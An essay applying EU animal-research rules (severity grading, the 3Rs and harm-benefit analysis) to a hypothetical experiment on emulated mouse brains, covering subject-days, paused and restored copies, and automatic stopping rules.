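Learned helplessness is a state in which an animal has stopped trying to escape, even when it could.

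These examples are only a first indication. Reviewers must also consider the animal's species, genotype, age and sex, any training it has had for the procedure, and what it went through in earlier procedures. Several small interventions on the same animal can add up to a higher grade. Pain relief, better housing and humane end-points can lower the grade. A humane end-point is a sign, chosen in advance, at which staff stop the procedure or kill the animal before its condition gets worse.

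Most of this scheme comes from the final report of the European Commission's *Expert working group on severity classification of scientific procedures performed on animals* (2009). The experts conceded that an animal's pain often can't be assessed objectively, so much of the grading depends on professional judgement. According to Norecopa's *Severity Classification*, even experts often grade the same procedure very differently, and EU countries still don't apply the categories uniformly.

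### Predicted and actual severity

The authority assigns the grade before the experiment starts, based on the worst effects an animal is likely to feel after the researchers have done what they can to reduce them. Afterwards the laboratory reports the severity of what each animal actually went through, and this goes into the official statistics. The two grades can differ widely. If a procedure may give some mice a severe infection, the authority grades it as severe. The laboratory should still report a mouse that never fell ill as mild, so the "mild" figures include animals that came to no harm.

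Judging actual severity has also proved difficult. The *Discussion paper for the purposes of promoting consistent reporting of statistical data* (2016) addressed three areas of the assessment where problems were likely to make the reported figures inconsistent.

The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are for 2023. Laboratories in the European Union and Norway reported 8.08 million uses of animals. An animal that goes through two separate procedures can count as two uses. The laboratories classed 51.9 per cent of uses as mild, 36.3 per cent as moderate, 8.7 per cent as severe and 3.1 per cent as non-recovery. The severe share was down from 10.9 per cent in 2018, and the number of severe uses fell from about 976,000 to about 703,000 over the same period.

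Some kinds of work have a far higher share of severe uses than the average. When laboratories produce antibodies in the abdominal fluid of live mice, a method now used almost entirely in France, 95 per cent of uses are severe. In basic research on the nervous system, the field closest to the emulated-mouse study, the share is 13.9 per cent, or about 88,000 severe uses in the year.

### The worst-off animal sets the grade

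Annex VIII grades a procedure by the most severe effects that "an individual animal" is likely to experience. The European Commission's experts wanted severity categories for procedures and harm-benefit analysis for projects. But a procedure's grade tends to carry over to the whole project, because a single severe procedure makes retrospective assessment compulsory and rules out the simplified administrative route. Hajosi and Grimm (2025), in *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out*, combine guidance from several countries into one method of review that grades each project by its most severely harmed animal.

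Grading each animal's harm separately makes sense because each animal feels only its own pain. If reviewers averaged harm over a group, one mouse in agony among 99 comfortable ones could go unnoticed, and a laboratory could improve the grade of a painful experiment by adding animals to which little happens. Separate grading also fits the 3Rs as usually understood, under which hurting more animals slightly is better than hurting fewer badly. The experts of 2009 advised reviewers to consider using more animals where this would let each one suffer less. Article 16 of the Directive applies the same idea to reuse. An animal that has been through a severe procedure may not normally be reused in place of a fresh animal, even though reusing it would reduce the number of animals used.

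Hajosi and Grimm illustrate the grading with an invented cancer study in 325 rodents:

| Group | Animals | Share of total | What happens to them | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 7.7% | A procedure under anaesthesia from which they never wake | Non-recovery |
| B | 50 | 15.4% | Tumours that progress until they kill | Severe |
| C | 100 | 30.8% | Tumours that cause moderate pain and distress | Moderate |
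| D | 150 | 46.2% | No adverse clinical effects expected | Mild |

The project is graded severe because of group B, although nearly half the animals should notice very little. It would still be severe if group B contained only one animal. Cancelling groups C and D would spare 250 animals but not change the grade. The researchers could lower the grade only by changing what happens to group B. If the study could still answer its question, they might kill those 50 animals before the disease caused more than brief moderate pain. The project would then be graded moderate, with the same number of deaths.

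Hajosi and Grimm want applicants to report the share of animals in each category as well, because the single grade doesn't show it. The official statistics already record each use separately. If the cancer study went as predicted, it would add 50 severe uses and 150 mild ones to the national total.

### Why numbers come second

In Hajosi and Grimm's method, the number of animals can influence a reviewer's judgement within a severity category but can't move a project into a different one. They argue that the Directive protects individual animals, and that using more animals doesn't make things worse for the one that suffers most. They also think a number of animals is correct or incorrect rather than high or low, since a study with even one animal too few can't answer its question and one with an animal too many breaks the law on reduction. Finally, they doubt that anyone could agree on what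 a high number is, because some fields need more animals than others and a fixed limit would favour the fields that need few.

Even if researchers can't get their result with fewer animals, a reviewer still has to decide whether the result is worth harming that many. The argument about correct numbers is therefore a weak reason to leave numbers out of the weighing. The same reasoning would also exclude severity, since a project that complies with the 3Rs causes only as much pain as its result requires. Yet Hajosi and Grimm rightly keep severity at the centre of their method. Reviewers also don't need to agree on what a high number is to see that, for equal results, hurting 10,000 mice is worse than hurting 100.

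The Directive also supports a larger role for numbers. Article 39 includes the numbers of animals in the harm that an authority must assess after a project. The rule about the worst-off animal applies to the severity grade, and Article 38 does not limit the harm-benefit analysis to that grade. Hajosi and Grimm expect some resistance on this point, because committee members often treat the total as a measure of harm.

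### Why a painless death does not count

Hajosi and Grimm read the Directive as not protecting animals' lives and as treating killing as a way to reduce harm. Much of the text supports this reading. Article 17 requires staff to kill an animal that would otherwise remain in moderate or severe pain after a procedure. Killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues does not count as a procedure. The preamble's reason for opposing experiments that run until the animal dies is the severe suffering before death.

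A few provisions are harder to read as rules about suffering. The preamble attributes intrinsic value to animals, and Article 13 requires researchers to cause as few deaths as possible when an experiment can't avoid death as its end-point. The Article 13 requirement could still be about suffering, since such deaths are usually painful.

Many ethicists disagree with the Directive about death. Persson, Rodriguez Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Killing in the Name of 3R?*, observe that the rules for animal research are based largely on welfare and neglect the idea that death can harm an animal. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* describes several moral objections to killing animals. Classical utilitarians object to killing an animal that would have had a good life because this leaves less welfare in the world, though they don't consider the loss a harm to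 the animal itself. Some preference utilitarians think death does harm the animal, because it misses experiences it wanted or would have wanted. On a rights view, killing an animal for research wrongs it by treating it as a mere instrument.

If death counted as a harm, the deaths of animals in the non-recovery category would add to the harm, which they currently do not. Staff could still kill a suffering animal if they judged that more pain would be worse for it than death.

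### The grade of the emulated-mouse study

If reviewers treat the copies as living mice, the whole emulated-mouse study is graded severe because 50 of the 400 copies can't escape the shocks. Annex VIII lists inescapable electric shock as severe. The laboratory could argue that its shocks are weak and belong with the annex's moderate example of stimuli that an animal can't escape, but it would need good evidence to overcome such a specific entry. The other 350 copies can learn to avoid the shocks, so the closest example for them is the mild one, a brief and mildly painful stimulus that the animal can successfully avoid. A cautious reviewer might still choose moderate for these copies, because they will have to take some shocks before they learn.

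Now suppose the laboratory wants to run 10,000 times as many copies, 4 million in all, in the same proportions. The total would rise from 800 subject-days to 8 million. Half a million copies would receive inescapable shocks, equal to about 71 per cent of all severe animal uses in the European Union and Norway in 2023. The 4 million copies would outnumber the mice that laboratories there used for the first time that year, about 3.56 million. But the grade would not change, because the worst-off copy would be no worse off than before.

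This gap in the grading matters less with living mice, because they cost money and take up space. Under the rule on reduction, a laboratory that needs 400 copies to test one edit also could not justify using 4 million for the same test. But it could propose to test 10,000 different edits on 400 copies each. Each sample size might be statistically correct, but the total would still be 4 million. For emulations, a reviewer therefore needs a measure of total harm alongside the grade.

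Subject-days, which count time as the subject lives it, provide part of such a measure. If reviewers used clock time instead, a laboratory could get long-lasting pain classified as short-term by buying faster computers. The total also doesn't depend on how the laboratory schedules the runs. The study would come to 800 subject-days whether all 400 copies ran together in 29 minutes or one after another over eight days.

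The measure is crude in that it counts a day of inescapable shocks the same as a quiet day. The laboratory should therefore report subject-days for each severity category, just as Hajosi and Grimm want the share of animals in each category reported. Here it would report 100 severe subject-days and 700 mild or moderate ones.

### Pausing, deleting and restoring

A laboratory can pause an emulated mind, which it cannot do with an animal. While a copy is paused, its simulated brain doesn't change, so it presumably feels nothing. Even a year-long pause in the middle of a shock therefore adds no subject-days and no suffering.

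Deletion is the nearest equivalent of a painless death, and under the Directive's approach it would add nothing to the harm. But the reason for killing laboratory animals is weaker for copies. Staff often have no way to end a mouse's lasting pain except by killing it, whereas they can pause a copy and keep its saved state. Nothing in the Directive favours either deletion or pausing. Someone who thinks that death deprives an animal of a future, however, could object to deletion and accept an indefinite pause, at least if the laboratory really might resume the run.

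Restoring a copy from a backup undoes the effects of the experiment, but the copy has still suffered. Suppose the laboratory shocks a copy of a mouse for two simulated days, returns it to its saved state and starts again, for 400 runs in all. The mouse starts each run with no injuries and no memory of a shock. The 400 runs involve as much pain as one run on each of 400 separate copies, and they also come to 800 subject-days. Reporting them as one subject would understate the harm.

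The Directive's rules on reuse fit perfectly restored copies poorly. Article 16 limits reuse because an animal carries its earlier experience into the next procedure, and it requires a vet's advice that takes the animal's lifetime experience into account. A perfectly restored copy carries nothing over from earlier runs, so it is reasonable to grade each run as the use of a fresh animal, as long as the laboratory counts every run.

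Erasing only the memory of the shocks is a similar case. It does not lower the grade, which depends on what the animal experiences "during the course of the procedure". An anaesthetic is different because it prevents the pain. Erasure can still help if it removes a fear that would have lasted, since that fear is a form of distress and possibly of lasting harm.

### Whether identical copies add up

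The count so far is based on the assumption that pain in 400 copies is 400 times as bad as the same pain in one. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) examines whether this kind of addition works when the copies are exactly alike. He imagines a computer that runs the emulated life of a woman called Alice many times. Each run has the same starting state, simulated surroundings and string of random numbers, so Alice lives exactly the same good life every time. No run affects another or the outside world.

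On the simplest view, each life has some value, and a thousand runs of the same life have a thousand times as much. Kent describes two intuitions against this. "Replication inferiority" is the view that running one person's life many times is worth less than running the same number of different people's lives. "Replication futility" is the stronger view that the repeats add nothing to the first run. He sees no good reason for it to matter whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another.

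One argument for futility comes from the nature of consciousness. If an experience depends only on how a system processes information, then the number of machines doing the processing may not matter, and all the identical runs may amount to a single experience. It is also hard to define what counts as one run, since in principle someone could divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as several computers doing the same thing. Kent finds some support for futility in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined two exact duplicates replacing him and judged this about as good as ordinary survival, although it would double the years to be lived. Kent doesn't claim to have a fully satisfactory answer.

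Kent writes about lives worth living, and most of his reasons don't apply to pain. He feels, for instance, that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting than one with a billion different people. That may be a reason not to create the extra Alices, but how bad a shock is doesn't depend on how interesting it is. He also suggests that it would be unfair to give Alice every life and other people none, but this has no bearing on whether a second copy's pain matters. The claim that identical runs produce only one experience does apply to pain, because if it is true, there is only one pain to count. However, it depends on an unsettled theory of consciousness, and if it is false, a laboratory that relied on it would undercount the harm by a factor of up to 400.

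The laboratory would have trouble using this argument anyway. If the runs in each group were deterministic and exactly alike, they would all give the same result, and the researchers would learn as much from one run per group as from 50 or 350. To learn anything from the extra copies, they would have to introduce differences, such as random noise in the neurons or small changes in the surroundings. Running exact duplicates would break the rule on reduction even if they added no harm.

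Small differences may not be enough to make the copies count separately. Kent argues that if exact repeats add nothing, near-exact repeats can add very little. His example is a life that differs from another only in the shade of one spot in the visual field, and only once or twice. But copies in a learning experiment should differ more than that, because some will learn faster than others and take far fewer shocks. A reviewer should count all 800 subject-days unless the laboratory can show that its runs are almost the same and explain why it needs so many.

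### Whether the edit changes the capacity to suffer

All of this assumes that an edited copy feels a shock as an ordinary mouse would. Experiments on living mice give some reason to doubt that. In 1999, a Princeton team led by Joe Tsien reported that mice with extra NR2B learned and remembered better than normal mice. NR2B is part of the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps strengthen the connection between two neurons when both are active at once.

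The same receptors also play a part in pain. In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found extra NR2B and stronger receptor responses in the mice's anterior cingulate cortex and insular cortex, two forebrain areas involved in pain, but not in the spinal cord. The altered mice behaved like normal ones in tests of acute pain, but reacted more strongly to injections of either of two substances that cause inflammation.

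*Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a later review, reports that after a formalin injection, the difference appeared only in the last phase of the response. With the other substance, the altered mice were more sensitive to touch one day and three days later. Inflammation can also raise NR2B without any genetic change. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* describes a long-lasting increase in the anterior cingulate cortex after persistent inflammation, and drugs that block NR2B reduced the animals' sensitivity. This makes it more likely that the extra NR2B prolonged the pain in the altered mice.

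According to the news report *Analgesics for Algernon* (2001), Tsien was not convinced that his mice felt more pain, while the neuroscientist James McGaugh called the evidence of prolonged pain responses "very convincing". The tests measured behaviour, so they can't completely settle the question, but reviewers rely on the same kind of evidence whenever they grade an animal's pain.

*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint about the ethics of brain emulation, considers the NR2B mice alongside two other lines of altered mice and concludes that a brain's capacity to suffer depends on how it became more intelligent, not on intelligence itself. Three lines of mice are weak evidence for such a general claim. The NR2B mice alone are enough to support the narrower claim that a change made to improve learning can unintentionally alter pain.

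Annex VIII already allows for this, since genotype is one of the factors in grading. In the emulated-mouse study, the 50 copies given inescapable shocks are graded severe whatever the edit does. The other 350 would rise from mild to moderate if the edit made their mild distress long-lasting instead of short-term.

A brief preliminary comparison of an edited and an unedited copy could miss such an effect. Wei and colleagues found no difference in acute pain, so measuring only the reaction to a single shock would not have distinguished the NR2B mice from normal ones. The researchers would have to follow both copies for several simulated days after a mild shock and check whether the edited one stays fearful or sensitive for longer. Three simulated days would take about 43 minutes of real time.

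## Necessity: replacing, reducing and refining experiments

After reviewers grade the harm in a project, they have to find out how much of it is necessary. They test this with the 3Rs, and a project that fails any of the three tests should not proceed, whatever its benefit. Vitale and Ricceri (2022), who have evaluated projects themselves, report in *The principle of the 3Rs between aspiration and reality* that applicants sometimes respond with formulaic sentences. Applicants can get away with this more easily when the standard is vague, and the standard for replacement is quite vague.

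### When an alternative counts as available

The European Union's Directive contains a broad and a narrow version of the replacement test. Article 4 requires the use of a "scientifically satisfactory" method without live animals "wherever possible". Article 13 forbids a procedure only if Union legislation recognises another method of "obtaining the result sought". For example, if a recognised method can show a toxicologist whether a chemical sensitises skin, testing it on animals is illegal. A neuroscientist who studies memory will find almost no recognised methods, because legislators mostly recognise methods for tests required by law. If only Article 13 counted, nearly all basic research would pass the replacement test automatically.

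A laboratory could argue for the narrower reading, since Article 4 is to be implemented "in accordance with Article 13", and parts of the preamble support each side. But Article 4 would add very little on replacement if it only repeated Article 13's narrower rule, so the broader reading is probably right.

Under either version, a lot depends on how the applicant describes the result. Cell cultures and patient records might show how a drug affects memory, but they can't show how it affects memory in mice. A reviewer therefore has to ask which of these the researchers need to know.

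### The policies of 2026

The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (June 2026) sets out 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations across 15 areas of law, from pesticides to food additives. Regulatory tests in the EU used over 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 per cent of them for chemical safety. The Commission admits that progress has been "too slow".

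Part of the reason is scientific. The biology of skin sensitisation is well understood, so a particular combination of non-animal methods can supply the information that regulators used to get from animals. For the effects of repeated doses, or for harm to reproduction, the new methods yield different information. Regulators would have to judge whether molecular changes predict illness in people, instead of looking for illness in animals. The European Commission accepts this change provided the new methods protect people and the environment as well as the old ones do. Some steps can start at once, some need further validation, and the hardest need changes to some laws and a new framework for assessing safety. The Commission will hold a conference by 2029 to review progress.

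Medicines regulators followed on 1 October, when their international coalition, ICMRA (2026), called on drug developers, manufacturers and regulators to adopt alternatives, including computer modelling, "wherever, and as soon as, possible". Any alternative has to be scientifically valid and acceptable to regulators as evidence. Most countries already see no scientific case for animal studies of generic drugs. ICMRA still calls ending all animal use in toxicity studies "a long-term goal". The newsletter HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), in *Regulators Agree Animal Testing Should End. Eventually*, reports a stricter standard for the routine testing of finished batches, under which regulators should approve an animal test only if no equivalent or better method exists.

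Several smaller steps came in the same months. EMA's *Voluntary data submission pilot to advance innovative alternatives to animal testing* (2026) lets developers submit data from new methods to the European Medicines Agency and get feedback. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), issued a rule clarifying that developers may use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before human trials. On 4 December, Redacción Médica's *Europa blinda la experimentación sin animales* (2026) reported that the EU's pharmaceutical reform widens the definition of a "non-clinical" study to allow for advanced technologies.

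Optimistic official predictions in this field have a mixed record. Shriver and John (2021), in *Neuroethics and Animals*, recall that in 2017 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, suggested to a Senate committee that toxicity testing would use no animals within ten years, a deadline now about a year away. All these policies also concern tests that companies run to satisfy regulators. The emulated-mouse study is basic research that no regulator has asked for, so none of the policies would change how an authority reviewed it.

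### Why a faithful emulation is an awkward replacement

An emulation clearly counts as a replacement under the Directive, because it is not a live animal. *Legal Frameworks and Controls for the Protection of Research Animals* quotes Russell and Burch's original definition of replacement as "any scientific method employing nonsentient material" that may take the place of methods using conscious vertebrates. A dish of skin cells meets both definitions, but a good emulation of a mouse may be sentient, in which case it would meet only the Directive's.

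According to IEET's summary of Sandberg's talk, a perfect copy of an animal in a computer is the logical endpoint of replacing experiments with simulations and "the ideal lab animal". But by his principle of analogy, the copy should get the same protection as the animal. The argument for replacement then becomes circular, because a perfect substitute would itself need replacing. A laboratory uses an emulation to avoid hurting a mouse, but the more faithfully the emulation reproduces the mouse, the better it works as a substitute and the stronger its own claim to protection.

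Classing an emulation experiment as a replacement takes it out of review altogether. On his blog, aleph.se, Sandberg worries that researchers will slip into thinking "It is just a simulation, it cannot feel anything". He adds that once people have classed something as not mattering, many have a motive to keep it that way. Treating emulations as replacements would write that classification into law. If Union legislation recognised emulation as a way of obtaining a particular result, Article 13 would forbid the laboratory to use living mice for that purpose and would leave the emulated mice with no protection.

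Refinement is a better label for switching from living mice to emulated ones. In its roadmap, the European Commission counts a switch to species that may feel less pain, including invertebrates, as refinement. An emulated mouse may also feel less than a living one, or nothing. If reviewers treated the switch as refinement, they would keep the emulated mice under review while still giving the laboratory credit for sparing the living ones.

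How much credit a laboratory deserves for replacing living mice with emulated copies depends on how many copies it uses and how likely they are to suffer. Suppose 400 copies would replace 100 mice, and reviewers put the chance that a copy suffers as a mouse does at 10 per cent. The copies' expected suffering then equals that of 40 mice, so the switch is an improvement. At 30 per cent it equals that of 120 mice, and the switch makes things worse. Nobody can currently defend a particular percentage. Expected suffering also obscures the risk of a much worse outcome, because the copies are all built alike and presumably either all suffer or none do. At 10 per cent, the laboratory accepts a one-in-ten chance of causing four times the harm it set out to avoid.

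Replacing animals with models raises the same concern about suffering only when an experiment needs a whole mind. A model of a liver, or of one type of synapse, can be extremely accurate without any reason to think that it feels. Article 13's preference for the animals least able to suffer also applies to models, so researchers should use the least complete model that answers the question. The laboratory could first try its edit in a model of the hippocampus alone, and if the connections there don't strengthen as expected, it would not need to shock a copy. But testing whether an edited mouse learns to avoid shocks requires a model with sensation, movement and a reason to avoid the shocks, and such a model might suffer.

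Emulation doesn't eliminate the use of living animals either. To map a brain's wiring, as they did for the fruit fly models, researchers have to slice the brain up, so emulating each new individual requires killing at least one animal. Researchers need further animals for validation.

### How many subjects are enough

The pass mark for reduction is the smallest number of animals that doesn't compromise the project's objectives. Researchers find it with a power analysis, which takes four inputs: the smallest difference worth detecting (δ), how much individuals vary (their standard deviation, σ), the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, which statisticians call power. With the common choices of 5 per cent for false alarms and 80 per cent for power, an experiment that compares the averages of two equal groups needs roughly this many animals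 in each:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and the 80 per cent power. Suppose mice take 30 trials on average to learn a task, with a standard deviation of 10 trials. To detect an improvement of 10 trials, the researchers need about 16 mice in each group. With 8, they would miss a real improvement of that size about half the time, and the animals would have suffered for an unreliable result. *Using the mouse to model human disease* warns that three or four animals are usually not enough. With 30 in each group, the researchers would hurt 28 more mice than necessary. Hajosi and Grimm call a number correct or incorrect in this sense.

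The correct number of animals still depends on a judgement, because someone has to choose δ. According to *Are biologically meaningful effect sizes a factor in study design?*, δ should normally be an effect that would warrant further study if researchers found it. Halving δ quadruples the number of animals, so in the example above, detecting an improvement of 5 trials takes about 64 mice per group.

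Researchers can also use fewer animals by reusing old results. In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency published a draft opinion on virtual control groups, which replace live untreated animals with records from earlier studies. *EMA proposes new method to reduce animal drug testing* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the draft applies to dose range finding studies, where the method would reduce the need for live control animals. Records from living animals become less useful as the colony, food and staff change. An emulation starts from the same saved state every time, so its records should stay comparable as long as the laboratory doesn't change the software or simulated surroundings.

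Suppose the laboratory in the emulated-mouse study has already measured the unedited mouse's average precisely and only has to run edited copies. The formula becomes n ≈ 8 × (σ/δ)². If the copies vary as much as the mice in the example, detecting an improvement of 1.5 trials takes about 350 copies. If only an improvement of at least 5 trials would matter, 32 copies would be enough, and the other 318 would be shocked unnecessarily.

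The expense of using living mice discourages researchers from looking for tiny effects. When an extra copy costs almost nothing, a laboratory can justify almost any sample size by choosing a smaller δ, the smallest effect the study is designed to detect. It could justify 3.5 million copies, for example, to detect an improvement of 0.015 of a trial. Reviewers of emulation studies would therefore have to examine the choice of δ and ask what anyone would do differently after learning of an effect that small.

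Researchers also learn little from extra copies about what they usually want to know, which is how the edit affects mice in general. All 400 copies come from one mouse, so they can show very precisely what the edit does to that mouse, but for a claim about mice in general the sample size is one. To support the general claim, the laboratory needs emulations of many different mice.

Emulations make it easier to stop an experiment early. The laboratory could run 50 copies, look at the results, and run the next 50 only if the answer is still unclear. The statistical analysis has to allow for these repeated looks, which otherwise raise the risk of a false positive. Each batch takes about 29 minutes, so even running all 400 copies this way takes under four hours. An authority could reasonably make testing in batches a condition of approval.

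### Surplus mice and failed emulations

A power analysis covers only the animals in the experiment. Laboratories also breed many animals that are never used in experiments, because they are the wrong sex, are kept only for breeding or tissue, or are left over from maintaining a supply. Understanding Animal Research's *EU-wide animal research statistics, 2022* counts 9,572,759 such animals in the EU and Norway, 80 per cent of them mice, compared with 9,237,542 used in research. In Germany, BfR's *Even the surplus animals count* reports about 2.6 million surplus or otherwise killed animals for 2021, compared with 1.86 million in experiments. The campaign group ECEAE complains that the EU's yearly statistics omit these animals.

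If death harms a mouse, counting surplus animals roughly doubles the harm of animal research. Under the Directive's approach, counting them adds much less, because most are presumably healthy and die painlessly.

Emulation would also produce a surplus, because a laboratory would build and discard many faulty mouse emulations before it had one that worked. An application to run 400 copies of the finished version would not include them. These failures may be worse off than surplus mice, since an emulation with a badly tuned pain system might be in pain from the moment it starts. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger warns that the first conscious machines would experience their own deficits and have "no representatives in any ethics committee".

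A model that almost works is probably more worrying than one that fails completely. Sandberg thinks a model that produces only noise, or something like an epileptic seizure, is likely not conscious, though in an article on MacSurfer he adds that the seizure is already closer to something worrisome.

Genetically altered animals are a better precedent here than surplus mice. The Directive defines a procedure to include any course of action "intended, or liable" to produce an animal that will suffer at least as much as it would from the insertion of a needle. This covers creating and maintaining a genetically modified line in that condition, so a laboratory needs approval to breed a line of sick mice as well as to experiment on them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should need approval to develop an emulation once a version might plausibly suffer, and it should report the subject-days of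 its prototypes. It could keep that total low by testing parts of the brain separately and by running each whole-brain prototype for a few simulated seconds before pausing it for inspection.

### Humane end-points and pain relief

Refinement requires that an experiment cause no more suffering than is needed to answer the research question. To set a humane end-point, researchers need a reliable warning sign and a schedule for checking it. In a study of a lethal infection, for example, staff might weigh the mice daily and kill any that have lost a fifth of their body weight, if earlier work shows that such mice don't recover. The researchers still learn which mice would have died, and those mice are spared the last and worst days of the illness.

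Article 14 requires anaesthesia unless it would be more traumatic than the procedure or "incompatible with the purpose of the procedure". Researchers must always use anaesthesia when they inflict serious injuries that may cause severe pain. They may not give a drug that stops an animal from showing pain unless they also relieve the pain. Anaesthesia is often incompatible with the purpose of experiments on pain itself. *Painful dilemmas*, a review of these experiments, finds that painkillers are usually unsuitable but that the experiments' design and the animals' housing and handling can be refined.

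In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. In the MacSurfer article, he thinks the virtual drugs might be "way better" than real ones. A real painkiller spreads through the body, takes time to work and has side effects, whereas a programmer could silence chosen neurons instantly and switch them on again afterwards.

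But the programmer would have to silence the right neurons. Silencing those that drive squealing and flinching would only hide the pain, and Article 14 forbids using drugs to do that. A copy that feels no pain could still suffer from fear or miserable surroundings. If reviewers follow the rules for animals, removing the pain would not exempt an experiment from review, just as anaesthetising a mouse does not.

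Some scientists have considered engineering living animals to feel less pain. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* objects that the 3Rs reduce ethics to harm and suffering, and neglect whether researchers interfere with an animal's abilities or treat it as a mere instrument. That objection has some force for an animal that has to live for years without pain to warn it of harm. But if an emulated copy exists for only two days in a simulated box, it seems clearly better for it to lose the ability to feel a shock than to feel one.

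Removing pain from the emulated-mouse study is difficult because the copies are supposed to learn from the shock. Pain has a sensory part, which registers where and how strong it is, and an affective part, which makes it unpleasant. Shriver and John explain that an animal can flick its tail away from heat by a spinal reflex, without involving the brain. But learning to avoid a place where something painful happened appears to rely on the brain regions that make pain unpleasant. A copy without the affective part might therefore jump at every shock and never learn to avoid one. The edit could also act through receptors that serve both learning and pain, as NR2B does in living mice, and a painkiller that blocked those receptors would remove what the study is testing.

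But the laboratory may not need shocks. If the edit is meant to improve learning in general, copies could learn to get through a maze for food, and reviewers should ask why that wouldn't do. If the question is about learning from danger, the laboratory can look for the weakest shock that still teaches an unedited copy. It can also end the experiment for each of the 350 copies as soon as that copy reliably avoids the shock, which for a fast learner might be well before the two days are up. The 50 copies that can't escape the shock can't learn to avoid it, so they need a separate justification. If the laboratory has none, removing them would also remove the severe part of the study.

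### Stopping rules at 100 times normal speed

According to the Directive's preamble, appropriate veterinary care "should be available at all times". That would do little for a copy running at 100 times normal speed. If a vet took five minutes to notice the copy's distress and reach the controls, eight hours and twenty minutes would pass for the copy. Any stopping rule therefore has to be automatic, and reviewers have to approve it before the run, since they can't correct it during the 29 minutes the run lasts.

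The program could check each copy once every simulated minute, or every 0.6 seconds of real time, for signs such as prolonged freezing, refusal to eat or very high levels of simulated stress hormones. It could also read the activity of any neuron, which no vet can do with a living mouse. Nobody knows which pattern of activity amounts to unbearable distress, so the laboratory would have to set the limits by comparison with living mice. But the edit may have changed how the signs relate to distress.

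The program can pause a copy instead of killing it. A false alarm with a living mouse may mean killing the animal and losing a data point, whereas a person can examine a paused copy and resume the run if nothing is wrong, which takes some staff time. The laboratory can therefore set its limits low. It could also run the first few copies at normal speed with a vet watching, check whether the program pauses them when the vet would have, and speed up the rest only if it does.

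An automatic stopping rule is harder to write for the 50 copies that can't escape. If the laboratory wants to see whether they give up trying, then giving up is both the sign of distress that should stop the run and the result the laboratory is waiting for. Reviewers could at most require the program to stop the shocks as soon as it has recorded that result. Article 14 similarly requires action to minimise an animal's suffering once the procedure has achieved its purpose.

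## Benefit: what an experiment is expected to yield and how often it does

Once a project has met the 3Rs, what the experiment will yield has to justify the remaining harm. The yield includes the outcome (new knowledge) and any later benefit from it, and reviewers can predict the outcome much better than the benefit.

### Direct and indirect benefit

When a manufacturer tests a new batch of an approved vaccine on animals, it learns whether that batch is safe. The benefit is direct, because the company can then release a safe batch for people to use. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* (Eggel and Grimm 2018) treats this as one of the few cases in which a reviewer can plausibly predict the benefit.

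Most experiments help indirectly, if they help at all. Eggel and Grimm cite a study that traced two drugs back through the scientific literature. Ivacaftor, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, depended mainly on 355 publications over 47 years, and the cancer drug ipilimumab on 433 publications over 46 years. Many of these reported basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. A reviewer could have judged what one of the early experiments would reveal but could hardly have foreseen the drug. Tracing successful drugs backwards doesn't show how many similar experiments led to no drug.

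### Whether basic research should have to promise a benefit

Article 38 requires only that a benefit be possible. Taken literally, this excludes almost nothing, since nobody can be sure that an experiment won't help someone in 500 years. Under the guidance, reviewers therefore consider what the benefit will be, who will receive it, when, and how likely it is. Eggel and Grimm object that these criteria make practical benefit the real test and rank knowledge last. In one scoring tool described in *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* (2025), health research can receive up to 10 points, while the advancement of knowledge and economic interests can each receive up to 5. In 2006 the neuroscientist Kevan Martin had to stop work on macaques in Zurich, partly because the ruling found no tangible short-term benefit to society.

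Eggel and Grimm think basic research can't pass a harm-benefit test. They argue that predicting an experiment's benefit requires knowing its result, and that if researchers already knew the result, the experiment would be unnecessary and illegal. But a reviewer can in principle estimate the chance of each result and what would follow from it, just as an insurer can price a policy without knowing which houses will burn down.

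Their practical argument is stronger. Reviewers have very little evidence for such estimates in basic research, and even in applied research, practical benefit depends heavily on things scientists don't control. Exubera, an inhaled insulin, worked but failed commercially because patients found the inhaler too big. A test of practical benefit also tempts applicants to promise too much. Grimm, Eggel and colleagues argue in *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions* (2017) that this puts the credibility of research at risk.

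Eggel and Grimm propose replacing harm-benefit analysis with a "harm-knowledge analysis". Reviewers would check that a project's design is sound and weigh its harm against what it would add to its field. Politicians would decide which fields are important enough to justify using animals, drawing on systematic reviews of the benefits each field has actually produced. These reviews might be repeated every 2 to 20 years, depending on the field.

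Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) agree in *Approved Ambiguities* that knowledge can be valuable in itself, but point out that all research, even a failed project, produces some knowledge. Reviewers who weigh harm against knowledge might therefore approve experiments that hurt animals "for no greater reason than general inquisitiveness". Checking the benefits years later is also too late for the animals, because the analysis is meant to stop unjustified experiments before they start.

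Eggel and Grimm partly answer this by asking reviewers to judge how important the new knowledge would be to its field. But it is hard to judge importance without asking what anyone would do with the knowledge, which brings practical use back in. A reasonable compromise is to ask about the next use of a result instead of the final one. A scientist who studies a receptor in mice shouldn't have to promise a treatment for dementia, but should be able to name a theory, an experiment or a decision that would change depending on the result. This test would usually rule out studies done out of idle curiosity, while most good basic research could pass it.

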